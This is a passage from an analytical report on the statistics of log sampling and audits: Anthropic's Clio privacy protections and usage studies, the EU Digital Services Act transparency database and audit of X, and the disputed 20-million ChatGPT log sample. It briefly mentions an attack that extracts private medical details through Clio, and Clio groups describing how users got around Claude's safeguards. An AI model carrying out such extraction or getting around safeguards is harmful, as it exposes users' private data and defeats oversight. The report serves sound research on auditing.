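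With ordinary data, then, summarising removes most private details and grouping removes nearly all the rest. The audit is weaker evidence about how often a published description exposes someone, because there are far fewer descriptions than conversations. At 100 conversations per group, the size that Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, 5,000 conversations make only 50 groups. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is consistent with leaks in up to 6% of them. (The paper's list of runs gives 25,000 conversations for this audit. That would make 250 groups and lower the limit to 1.2%.)

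The grader correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test descriptions. However, the researchers had created the unsafe descriptions by inserting fictional private details into safe ones. Such details are probably easier to spot than a set of harmless-looking facts that together fit only one person.

The audit also did not include attempts to extract information. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker could extract private medical details from invented conversations despite the layered protections.

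In 2026, before publishing some group descriptions, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The team could not identify anyone, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues studied a kind of attack that Anthropic considers possible but impractical. They reply that the Imperial audit does not rule it out. Clio has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to provide for free-text descriptions, so the evidence for its safety covers only the attacks that people have tried.

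### How samples and minimum sizes hide rare behaviour

The studies in the 2024 paper cover only Anthropic's consumer plans, so they have gaps in coverage like those of OpenAI's usage study. They also used two sampling methods. For general usage, the researchers drew 1 million conversations, each with the same chance. To compare languages, they drew replies at random and then kept one entry per conversation, which left 2.28 million. If q is the chance of drawing any one reply, a conversation with L replies enters the sample with probability

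1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

If q is 1%, a conversation with 2 replies has a 2% chance of being sampled, and one with 40 replies has a 33% chance, so shares from the two methods are not comparable. The same is true of the two methods in OpenAI's usage studies.

Minimum group sizes limit which behaviours any sample can reveal. Suppose Clio drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations. To form its own group, a behaviour must then occur in at least 50 conversations per million in a sample of 1 million, or 200 per million in a sample of 250,000. If lyric requests occurred in 60 conversations per million, the rate assumed per record in the song lyrics case, the smaller sample would contain about 15, too few to form a group.

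Those 15 would probably stay in the results, because k-means places every conversation in some group. They might join a large group about songwriting, whose title would not mention them. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish, which can combine unrelated activities. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

After the Imperial audit, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. This should improve privacy, but if the minimum doubles, a behaviour must be twice as common before it becomes visible. Withholding a small count also doesn't always hide it. If a report lists 70% of a group of 100 conversations under "low" frustration and 29% under "medium", a reader can work out that the remaining one was "high". Anthropic accepts this unless it reveals something about an identifiable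 person, a small group or an organisation.

Staff remove further material by hand. In three studies for outside researchers in 2026, they altered or removed 2% to 3% of the open-ended groups, which held 3% to 4% of the conversations. Some of these groups described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so counting such attempts from the published groups would give too low a figure.

### Comparing the studies over time

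The Economic Index, Anthropic's best-known series of usage studies, reports the kinds of work people do with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that the first edition, in February 2025, used Clio to analyse about a million conversations from seven days. The September 2025 edition added business use through the API and compared regions, although in 2024 Tamkin and colleagues had listed the lack of geographic analysis as one of Clio's protections against misuse.

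For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about each conversation from November 2025, such as whether it was for work, study or personal use. The next edition used a million conversations from 5 to 12 February. PPC Land reported that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of use, partly because the sampling week overlapped with academic breaks. That drop alone would raise the other shares. A use that made up 40% of conversations in November would reach about 43% in February without becoming more common relative to other non-coursework uses.

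The June 2026 edition replaced seven-day samples with a continuous one that takes some conversations every day. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends in chat and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks. This did not distort the earlier editions much, because a seven-day sample always includes one weekend. But an unusual week could distort the results. On 14 and 15 April, around the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were about eight times as common as on an average day in May. In a sample of those two days and five ordinary ones, the share of tax-related conversations would be about three times its normal level.

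Comparisons with an older edition are safest when they use the same week of the year, products and questions. Even then, a newer Claude model may label the same conversation differently. Work can also move between products, as programming may have done in OpenAI's study. Anthropic reported that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, while coding was moving to the API.

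Many later studies count sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, EconoTimes reported on a study of 207,049 sessions from August and September 2026, but did not say whether Anthropic had used Clio. In that study, data analysis made up 33.7% of chat and Cowork sessions, and generating ideas only 4.2%. Anthropic suggested that some idea generation may take place in sessions labelled as other tasks, which can happen whenever a long session gets only one label.

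### Who can open the conversations

Suppose a study finds that 4% of conversations contain "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic gives this phrase as an example of a label that may exaggerate ordinary legal guidance. To check whether it does, a reader would need to see the conversations, and Clio is designed to prevent that.

Outside researchers had the same problem in the 2026 pilot. Anthropic (2026) ran studies designed by groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations themselves. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic concedes that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. It withheld the results of one Oxford question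 because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude. The Imperial team could not have found such errors because it received only the descriptions.

The obstacle is a rule about access, since Anthropic can still link groups to conversations for as long as it stores them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* sets out the difference between research runs and safety runs:

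| | Research run | Safety run |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group sizes | Yes | No |
| Final check for private details | Yes | No |
| Results can lead to individual accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Researchers, and sometimes the public | A few authorised staff |

In a safety run, staff look for suspicious groups of conversations. Designated members of the Trust and Safety team can then read the flagged conversations in a secure environment and investigate the accounts. Anthropic allows this access to consumer conversations when enforcing its Usage Policy requires a review, and only for staff who need it for that review. Staff may also read conversations that users agree to share when giving feedback. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

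One investigation began with a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Neither the group's description nor any single conversation would have been enough to show that the accounts were coordinated.

When a research run reveals violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. The team would presumably have to find the accounts involved through its own monitoring.

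### Ways to allow some tracing

One option between publishing conversations and publishing only groups is to replace each account name with a code, called a *pseudonymous identifier*, and have a separate custodian hold the key that links codes to accounts. A reviewer could then link records from the same person and ask the custodian to retrieve a disputed record. The court in the song lyrics case ordered something similar, though Anthropic kept the key.

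Anthropic already uses parts of this approach. When its staff directly review answers from some interview studies, the answers are separated from the user's ID. For the June 2026 Economic Index, it linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to up to 20 of their sessions each, which requires some way to match records from the same person.

Even when a pseudonym replaces a user's name, the text of a conversation can identify its author. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and one conversation mentions a town where 1 in 1,000 of them live, a job held by 1 in 500 and an illness that affects 1 in 200. If these facts are independent, only about one user fits all three. Keeping the same pseudonym for years increases the risk, because each new conversation adds clues. Issuing new pseudonyms for every study reduces the risk, but then nobody can follow a person's use over time. Anthropic's rules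 for later interviews allow it to analyse one person's answers from several studies together, which is useful for research but requires a lasting link between those answers.

Another option is a *secure review room*, where approved researchers read conversations on computers that prevent copying, and staff check the researchers' notes before the notes leave the room. Reviewers would see the full context, so they could tell sound legal guidance from bad advice. But strangers would still be reading private conversations, and the company would control who entered and which notes came out. Other researchers could not easily repeat the work. It would also be slow, and Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive even though nobody read any conversations.

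A company could instead let independent reviewers check a random subset. For a study of 250,000 conversations, they might read 400, or 0.16%. If they agreed with 90% of Claude's labels, the margin of error on that rate would be about 3 percentage points. They could publish the error rate, or use their labels to correct the study's results, without publishing any text. For a common category, this gives more evidence per conversation exposed than the other options. As with a hashed log, the company should fix the list of conversations before the reviewers choose the random numbers.

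Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, and 400 random conversations would probably miss a rare behaviour. Oversampling conversations that look risky would help but would also expose more of the most sensitive ones.

The options can be combined by having independent reviewers read a random subset of pseudonymised conversations in a secure room. They would still be reading conversations that users may have expected nobody to read. Asking users for permission would meet this objection, but people who agree may have less to hide than those who refuse.

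## Identifiers and audit samples under the EU's Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) partly determines how much outsiders can trace on online platforms, whereas Anthropic makes that decision itself for its Clio studies. Platforms such as TikTok and Facebook use automated systems to find and remove posts, and each removal is an output of such a system. When a platform removes or restricts content, Article 17 requires it to give the affected user a *statement of reasons*. Article 24(5) requires the platform to send that statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Unlike the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, these rules already apply. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements that eight social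 media platforms submitted in the second half of 2025, or about 40 a second.

### One entry and where its trail ends

The entry below is invented, but its fields come from the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical instructions for platforms that submit statements.

| Field | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| uuid | 5d0c7a1e-83b2-4f6d-9e27-c41a60b8f935 | The database's own identifier |
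| puid | vid-8841207 | The platform's identifier for the statement |
| platform_name | Example Video | Who took the decision |
| content_date | 2025-11-03 | When the user posted the content |
| application_date | 2025-11-03 | When the restriction began |
| created_at | 2025-11-04 09:16:55 | When the statement entered the database |
| source_type | Own voluntary initiative | Whether a notice prompted the decision |
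| automated_detection | Yes | Whether software found the content |
| automated_decision | Fully automated | How far software took the decision |
| decision_visibility | Removal of content | The restriction |
| decision_ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Breach of the law or of the platform's rules |
| category | Violence | The kind of breach |
| content_type | Video | What the platform restricted |
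| territorial_scope | All 27 EU countries | Where the restriction applies |
| decision_facts | "The video showed a serious injury." | The platform's account, in free text |

Each puid must be unique within its platform. If the platform sends a second statement with the same puid, the database rejects it and returns the first, so an accidental resubmission does not create a duplicate.

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether the software was right to remove this video. The entry gives the rule, the dates and the fact that no person took the decision, but not the video, its web address or the name of the account. The only content identifier the database accepts is a product barcode, which can identify a withdrawn toy but not a video. The entry also has no field for the classifier's name or version, so the journalist could not tell whether a run of bad removals began with a software update.

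The puid should lead to the platform's internal record, but only the platform can look it up. For the content itself, the European Commission's *General FAQ* refers researchers to Article 40 of the Act, under which they can apply for access to platform data. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that this access has not been reliable. The person who posted the video knows what it showed, but may also have trouble following up on the decision. HateAid (2025), an organisation that supports people facing online abuse, found that missing reference numbers and incomplete feedback make it nearly impossible for users to follow up on decisions.

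The entry disappears from the search page after 180 days (early May 2026) and from the public download files after 540 days (late April 2027). After that, the Commission keeps the file in internal storage, and the public can see only aggregated statistics.

### Drawing a sample from the database

By default, the "sample" that users can download from the search page contains the latest 1,000 results. At 40 statements a second, they could all come from the same half-minute. Anyone who wants a probability sample has to draw it from the daily files, which contain every statement submitted that day. The files took up at least 4.1 terabytes by October 2024, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency database tools*. Each file comes with a hash for checking that the download is intact.

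A simple random sample of the whole database would be mostly withdrawn shopping listings. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a private website that summarises the files, attributes hundreds of millions of statements a month to Google Shopping alone. A researcher studying social media should therefore stratify by platform.

A sample also depends on whether statements are selected by the date of the decision or the date of submission to the database. In the second half of 2025, the median delay between the two was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. A sample of statements submitted in December would therefore include many decisions from November and miss many made in December. The 131 million statements that *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls a representative sample cover only one month, November 2023.

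### Implausible and missing entries

Since outsiders can't see the content, studies of the database mostly look for entries that contradict each other or the platforms' own reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined all 353 million statements that eight platforms submitted in the first 100 days. Every platform met the formal requirements, but most left out optional details, and the entries often didn't match the platforms' reports.

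Trujillo and colleagues found many of the same problems two years later. X labelled almost all of its statements, some 218,000, as concerning synthetic media, a category meant for artificially generated or altered content. It labelled only a few dozen as concerning text, though the network consists largely of text. X also reported making practically all of the decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared. That would require people to notice, report and review nearly every post by hand within a day. More likely, X's software fills in the same values each time. TikTok never used the synthetic media label, so the database can't show how much AI-generated content either platform removes.

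Platforms must also publish transparency reports with totals, and since July 2025 these have followed a common template. The next table compares the two sources for decisions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, from July to December 2025.

| Platform | Database, millions | Own report, millions | Database as share of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 107% |
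| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 91% |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 3% |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.6% |
| X | None | 20.87 | 0% |

For the last four platforms, the database is a poor sampling frame. Even a random sample of YouTube's entries would come from a set less than a hundredth the size of the one YouTube reports. The gaps also distort comparisons between platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites an earlier finding that TikTok takes nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. In the database for late 2025, the ratio is about 280, but if the platforms' own reports are right, TikTok took only about 4.5 times as many own-initiative actions per user as X.

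Some differences may have innocent causes. The Act does not require statements for deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam, and platforms may count actions differently. Trujillo and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as inconsistencies and do not say which source is right. Close agreement, as at Instagram, does not prove that either source is complete, because a platform could omit the same decisions from both.

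Snapchat's gap is reversed for decisions that began with a user's notice of illegal content. The database has 1.76 million such decisions, while Snapchat's report has 2,961. A random sample of these database entries could therefore consist mostly of decisions that Snapchat does not count as responses to legal notices.

The automation markers are unreliable too. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) noted that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but marked no database entry as fully automated. The contradiction persisted in the second half of 2025. Pinterest, whose report also claims very high automation, marked 99% of its entries as found without automation and decided with partial automation. A study of AI mistakes that sampled only entries marked "fully automated" would miss all three platforms' automated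 decisions.

### What the audit rules require

The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for the auditors' work and gives them access to all the data they need, including personal data and other data the public can't see.

Under Article 12 of the regulation, the auditor must choose the sample size and method without interference from the platform, and must aim to minimise *detection risk*, the risk of missing a relevant error or omission in what the platform provides. The sample must be representative of the data. Where appropriate, the auditor must consider the whole audit period, changes to the service, personalisation and particular groups such as minors. The audit report must justify the sample size and method.

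The regulation sets no minimum sample size, confidence level or margin of error. Its introductory text suggests stating a margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable, but only as an example. Article 12 also does not require a list of the sampled items or their identifiers, so a report can comply with it even if no one can use the report to draw the same sample again.

The more general rules on evidence require it to be relevant, sufficient and reliable in the auditor's judgement. The report must describe each test and its result, the source of the evidence, and the period it covers. It must also state a *materiality threshold*, the amount of error beyond which the auditor's conclusion would change. The auditor must assess whether the information that the Act requires a platform to publish is free of material errors and omissions.

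The auditor judges compliance against criteria based on the platform's own benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls the disclosure of these benchmarks useful because readers can at least see what "compliant" meant. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so overall opinions look worse than the conclusions behind them. Compact (2026) reports that 19 platforms received negative opinions in the second audit year, though only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative.

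### The 2025 audit of X

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by the accounting firm BDO, covers X from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X had replaced its first auditor, FTI Consulting, which had written a relatively critical report. BDO gave a negative overall opinion only because it could not assess ten provisions that the Commission was investigating; otherwise the opinion would have been "positive with comments".

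On the duty to send statements to the database, BDO's conclusion was positive. It took four steps:

1. It asked X's staff, who described a program that updates the database every hour.
2. It checked that the program was set to run as described and to leave out personal data.
3. It inspected material on statements of reasons and noted that X had submitted its decisions without undue delay.
4. It inspected a further item or items and found no personal data.

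The report does not give the number of decisions BDO examined or explain how it selected them. Words that would identify the inspected material are missing from the published text, apparently because of redactions. The appendix on sampling methodology describes asking, observing and inspecting, but gives no sample size. BDO also applied no materiality threshold for this duty and did not define "undue delay", although it used a limit of seven days for another duty. It had given a high rating to both the inherent risk of a breach and the risk that X's own controls would miss one.

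The evidence supports the claim that X had a program designed to submit statements and that the material BDO inspected showed no problem, but it only weakly supports the claim that X submitted all the statements it should have. Trujillo and colleagues report that X has sent only statements about illegal content since the database opened, including during the audit period. Yet X's own report for the following half-year lists 20.87 million decisions based on its terms. Even if many of these involved spam, an auditor would need to explain the rest.

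To find such a gap, an auditor has to draw decisions from X's internal log and look for each one's puid in the database. Statements drawn from the database and traced back to X's records will all match, because X submitted them all. If 90% of the decisions that needed a statement had none, 25 random draws from the log would almost certainly reveal the gap. BDO does not say which way it traced.

A positive conclusion can also go out of date quickly. From 1 July 2025, the day after the audit period ended, X submitted almost nothing for eight weeks. The Commission changed the database's format the same day, which may have broken X's program. The drop in submissions doesn't show that BDO was wrong about the earlier months.

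BDO's test of X's transparency report has a similar limit. In the 11 steps it lists, BDO mostly confirmed that the report existed and contained the required kinds of information. None of the steps describes recalculating a figure from X's records or checking the error rates that the Act requires platforms to give for automated moderation.

### Testing a control and estimating an error rate

Auditors often use small samples to test a *control*, a process meant to prevent or catch errors, such as X's hourly program. Suppose an auditor draws 25 decisions at random and finds that the program submitted every one correctly. If the program failed half the time, the chance of 25 correct submissions would be about 1 in 34 million. The auditor can safely conclude that the program generally works.

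The same sample is much weaker evidence about how often the program fails. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 12%. For a sample this small, the exact calculation behind the rule gives a slightly lower limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113, or about 11%

If 11% of TikTok's 169 million statements were wrong, that would be about 19 million statements. The next table gives the same limit for larger samples.

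| Random items checked, none wrong | Highest error rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

One error among the 25 would raise the limit to 17.6%. The limits apply to each group separately, so showing an error rate below 1% in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take at least 7,176 items.

A small sample works best when software treats every item the same way, because one correct result is then good evidence about the others. For example, a small sample can show whether a program attaches a date to each statement. But 25 correct decisions in English would be little evidence that a classifier correctly judged a sarcastic post in Maltese. To estimate how often moderation is wrong, an auditor would have to draw several hundred decisions from the platform's log, retrieve the content through its identifiers and have qualified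 people judge each case. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that at least two people label every item and that a panel of experts settle disagreements.

### What the published accuracy figures describe

The common template requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall (also called sensitivity) of their automated moderation. Most of the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected are close to perfect, but they cannot all reflect performance on ordinary traffic.

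If the three figures describe the same set of items, they reveal what share of that set broke the rules. Let v be that share, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall. The system misses v(1 − R) of the items and wrongly flags vR(1 − P)/P. Together these errors must equal 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / ( 1 − R + R(1 − P)/P )

The last column of the table applies this formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
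|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Roughly 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | Roughly three-quarters |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
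| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

TikTok's figures are consistent with a test set made up almost entirely of violations, such as videos its system had already flagged. Recall measured on such a set is almost meaningless, because the set would include few violations the system missed. Facebook's lower recall may come from a more demanding test that included ordinary posts, so it would be a mistake to rank the two systems by these numbers.

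Snapchat's figures cannot come from one set of items, because 94% precision and 95% recall would mean an accuracy of at least about 89%. The figures may be averages over countries, since Snapchat reported them by country instead of by language.

Accuracy is not very informative when violations are rare. A system that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's 98.9% accuracy on its user content set, and YouTube's reported recall means its system caught about 1 violation in 700.

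Platforms disclose little about how they sampled the items behind such figures. The Act also requires risk assessment reports, and Sekwenz and colleagues compared the first ones, from 2023. Snapchat disclosed the most, describing daily random samples, confidence intervals and a 5% margin of error. But a margin of 5 percentage points requires only about 385 items and is too wide to be useful for rare violations, whereas estimating a prevalence of 1% to within 5% of its value requires about 152,000. YouTube described "statistically significant samples" without giving a size, LinkedIn gave neither a sample size nor confidence intervals, and Meta mentioned only "continuous testing".

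Appeals provide a check that does not depend on the platforms' test sets, but users choose which decisions to contest. Agence Europe reported Commission figures showing that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years. People are more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably lower than 30%. Many people also never appeal a wrong decision, so the roughly 50 million reversals don't include every mistake.

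## The disputed sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, news publishers suing OpenAI sent the company a list of nearly 20 million ChatGPT conversations to be used as evidence. The size of this sample is public, unlike the size of BDO's samples at X. The dispute is about what OpenAI did with the conversations before handing them over.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. The Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), The Intercept and the digital publisher Ziff Davis brought similar suits. A federal court in New York handles all of these cases together with suits by authors. The publishers allege that OpenAI copied millions of their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces some of that text for users. As in the song lyrics case, the evidence of what ChatGPT reproduced is in the logs.

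### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs related to their content, and OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them. In an objection filed on 24 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, and that it can then search only a little metadata, such as the creation date. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentions The New York Times, so the two sides agreed to decompress a sample.

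On 20 May 2025 the publishers proposed a method that would have needed more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, but then accepted OpenAI's number. In a later motion, they describe this as an initial step that left them free to ask for more (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

The table shows how precisely each sample, if drawn at random, could measure two rates. One rate, 10 per million, is the low end of the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to be relevant. The other, 1.2 per million, is the rate of verbatim copying that OpenAI's expert later reported.

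| Conversations | Expected cases at 10 per million | Relative margin | Expected cases at 1.2 per million | Relative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 200 | 14% | 24 | 40% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 6% | 144 | 16% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 1.7% | 1,680 | 5% |

A sample of 20 million conversations is enough to estimate how often users' chats touch on the publishers' work, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often ChatGPT copies that work verbatim. To measure verbatim copying with the 11.3% margin of error used in the lyrics case, the parties would have needed about 250 million conversations.

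The court put the sample at less than 0.05% of the logs OpenAI had kept, which implies more than 40 billion logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) gives 0.5%, which would imply only 4 billion, although the same article mentions "tens of billions". The difference hardly affects the precision of a rate estimated from the sample, but it changes any estimate of the total number of copies tenfold.

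The publishers picked the conversations from a metadata list that OpenAI had given them months earlier. This was sensible, because OpenAI could not choose favourable conversations and the publishers could not see what was in them. The filings describe the selection only as careful and meant to be representative. If the publishers took equal numbers from each month, for example, the analysis would need weights, as in the lyrics case. The sampling unit also differs from the lyrics case, because one conversation usually contains several prompt-output pairs.

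OpenAI then had to retrieve, decompress and de-identify the conversations. It estimated that de-identification alone would take three to four weeks.

### Why the court ordered the whole sample

On 14 October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations. OpenAI refused, arguing that it had agreed only to create a sample in which the parties could search for relevant material. It offered to look for the publishers' works with search terms and *n-gram matching*, which finds runs of n consecutive words that also appear in an article. The publishers estimated that between 200 and 1,200 of the conversations would be relevant. OpenAI proposed to supply only metadata, such as labels from classifiers, for the rest.

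Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's order that OpenAI hand over the whole sample reached the parties on 10 November. On 3 December, she refused to reconsider. OpenAI (2025) quotes her reasons in an updated objection of 10 December: the conversations are relevant to the publishers' claims if they contain copies of articles, and to OpenAI's defences if they contain "other user activity".

That second reason applies even to conversations with no news in them. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the originals. Lee explains that logs of all kinds of requests can show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' articles. The millions of conversations about other things would be OpenAI's evidence if it argued that people rarely use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper.

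There is also a statistical reason to hand over the full sample. If OpenAI ran the search and passed on only the matches, the publishers could not try a different search to check what the first one had missed.

OpenAI's best argument was that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after de-identification removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers. OpenAI added that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure. It also pointed out that Anthropic had volunteered its full sample in the lyrics case, so the California court never had to weigh users' privacy against a demand for whole conversations.

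Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but found that handing over the conversations would burden users very little. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). He relied on the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, their de-identification, and a protective order restricting how the parties may use them. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure.

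### The test of deleted chats

The 20 million conversations came from logs that OpenAI had kept, which raised the question of whether the conversations it had not kept were different. The order of 16 May 2025, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), describes a hypothetical that the judge gave the parties in January, in which a user who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete the chat to avoid trouble. If many users did so, the remaining logs would understate the copying.

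Three days earlier, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, Wang (2025) had ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. She then asked the parties how to find out whether deleted chats differed from the others.

OpenAI's *[Proposed] Order re* (2025), a draft for the judge to sign, sets out a test:

1. OpenAI draws 5 million rows at random from all chats by US users on the consumer plans between 14 April and 14 May 2025. Each row contains prompts and the corresponding replies. The sample size comes from the lyrics case.
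2. It draws another 5 million rows from the same period, leaving out chats that users had deleted and those made with the "Temporary Chat" feature.
3. It counts how often the prompts in each sample contain the name or web domain of a publication in the case, or the word "paywall".
4. It gives the publishers the two sets of counts, but none of the text.

If the publishers found no material difference, OpenAI would no longer have to keep deleted chats.

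The weakness of this test is that it compares undeleted chats with all chats, most of which may also be undeleted. If d is the share of chats that are deleted (counting temporary ones), then

expected gap between the samples = d × (rate in deleted chats − rate in undeleted chats)

Suppose undeleted chats produce 60 hits per million and deleted chats produce 120. Samples of 5 million would then give these results:

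| Share deleted | Hits, all chats | Hits, undeleted chats | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 400 | 300 | 100 | 26 |
| 5% | 315 | 300 | 15 | 25 |

At the usual 5% significance level, the test would detect the difference about 97% of the time in the first case but only about 9% of the time in the second, although deleted chats are twice as likely to produce a hit in both. OpenAI would need more than 100 million rows in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference when 5% of chats are deleted.

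Drawing one sample from deleted chats alone would be much better. Five million deleted chats would produce 600 hits, compared with 300 from five million undeleted chats, whatever share of chats users delete. Even 500,000 chats of each kind would probably be enough, with about 60 hits among the deleted chats and 30 among the undeleted ones.

In the draft's defence, the test is least sensitive when deletion has the least effect on the overall rate. If 5% of chats are deleted, the true rate in the example is 63 per million, and the undeleted chats alone would give 60. The test would reveal a gap large enough to distort the overall rate badly. For example, if deleted chats were 20 times as likely as undeleted ones to produce a hit, the counts would be 585 and 300.

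The choice of search terms is harder to defend. The search could miss someone who pastes the opening of an article and asks ChatGPT to continue it, because that person may not mention the newspaper or a paywall. A request for the Times's view of a film would count as a hit, even though the reply might copy nothing. In June 2025 the publishers told the court that the plan would not produce statistically reliable results (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI chat sampling plan not statistically reliable, news outlets tell US court*).

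The draft is unsigned, and it is unclear whether Wang adopted it or changed it. She had ordered the sampling on 29 May, and the publishers' later motion refers to its results, so OpenAI did carry out some version of the test. The results are redacted in the public copy of the motion. OpenAI writes on its web page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that it has restored users' control over their chats. This suggests the general duty to keep deleted chats has ended, but the judge could have lifted it regardless of what the test showed.

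### Allegations, answers and findings

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on 15 January 2026 the judge called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended.

By then the publishers were calling for sanctions, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang postponed a decision on sanctions but ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text. These appear to be two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had assembled for its own tests.

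On 9 July 2026 the publishers filed a full motion for sanctions. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also asked it to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. The publishers want to keep using the sample themselves to show how ChatGPT works, but not as a representative set.

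An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In its formal reply in August, the company denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the publishers' motion an "end run around proving their case". Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the publishers had based their request on routine practices and a mischaracterisation of events.

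The table separates the claims from what the court has decided. OpenAI's answers come partly from its earlier filings and letters.

| Subject | What the publishers allege | OpenAI's answer | The court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | OpenAI deleted billions of chats after the Times sued, and over 1 million sampled ones despite the order of 13 May 2025 | It did not violate the order | No finding; in February 2026 Wang called compliance an "ongoing issue" |
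| Compression | On at least 24 occasions OpenAI compressed logs, tens of billions in all, which made them unsearchable | The volume of data makes compression necessary | No finding |
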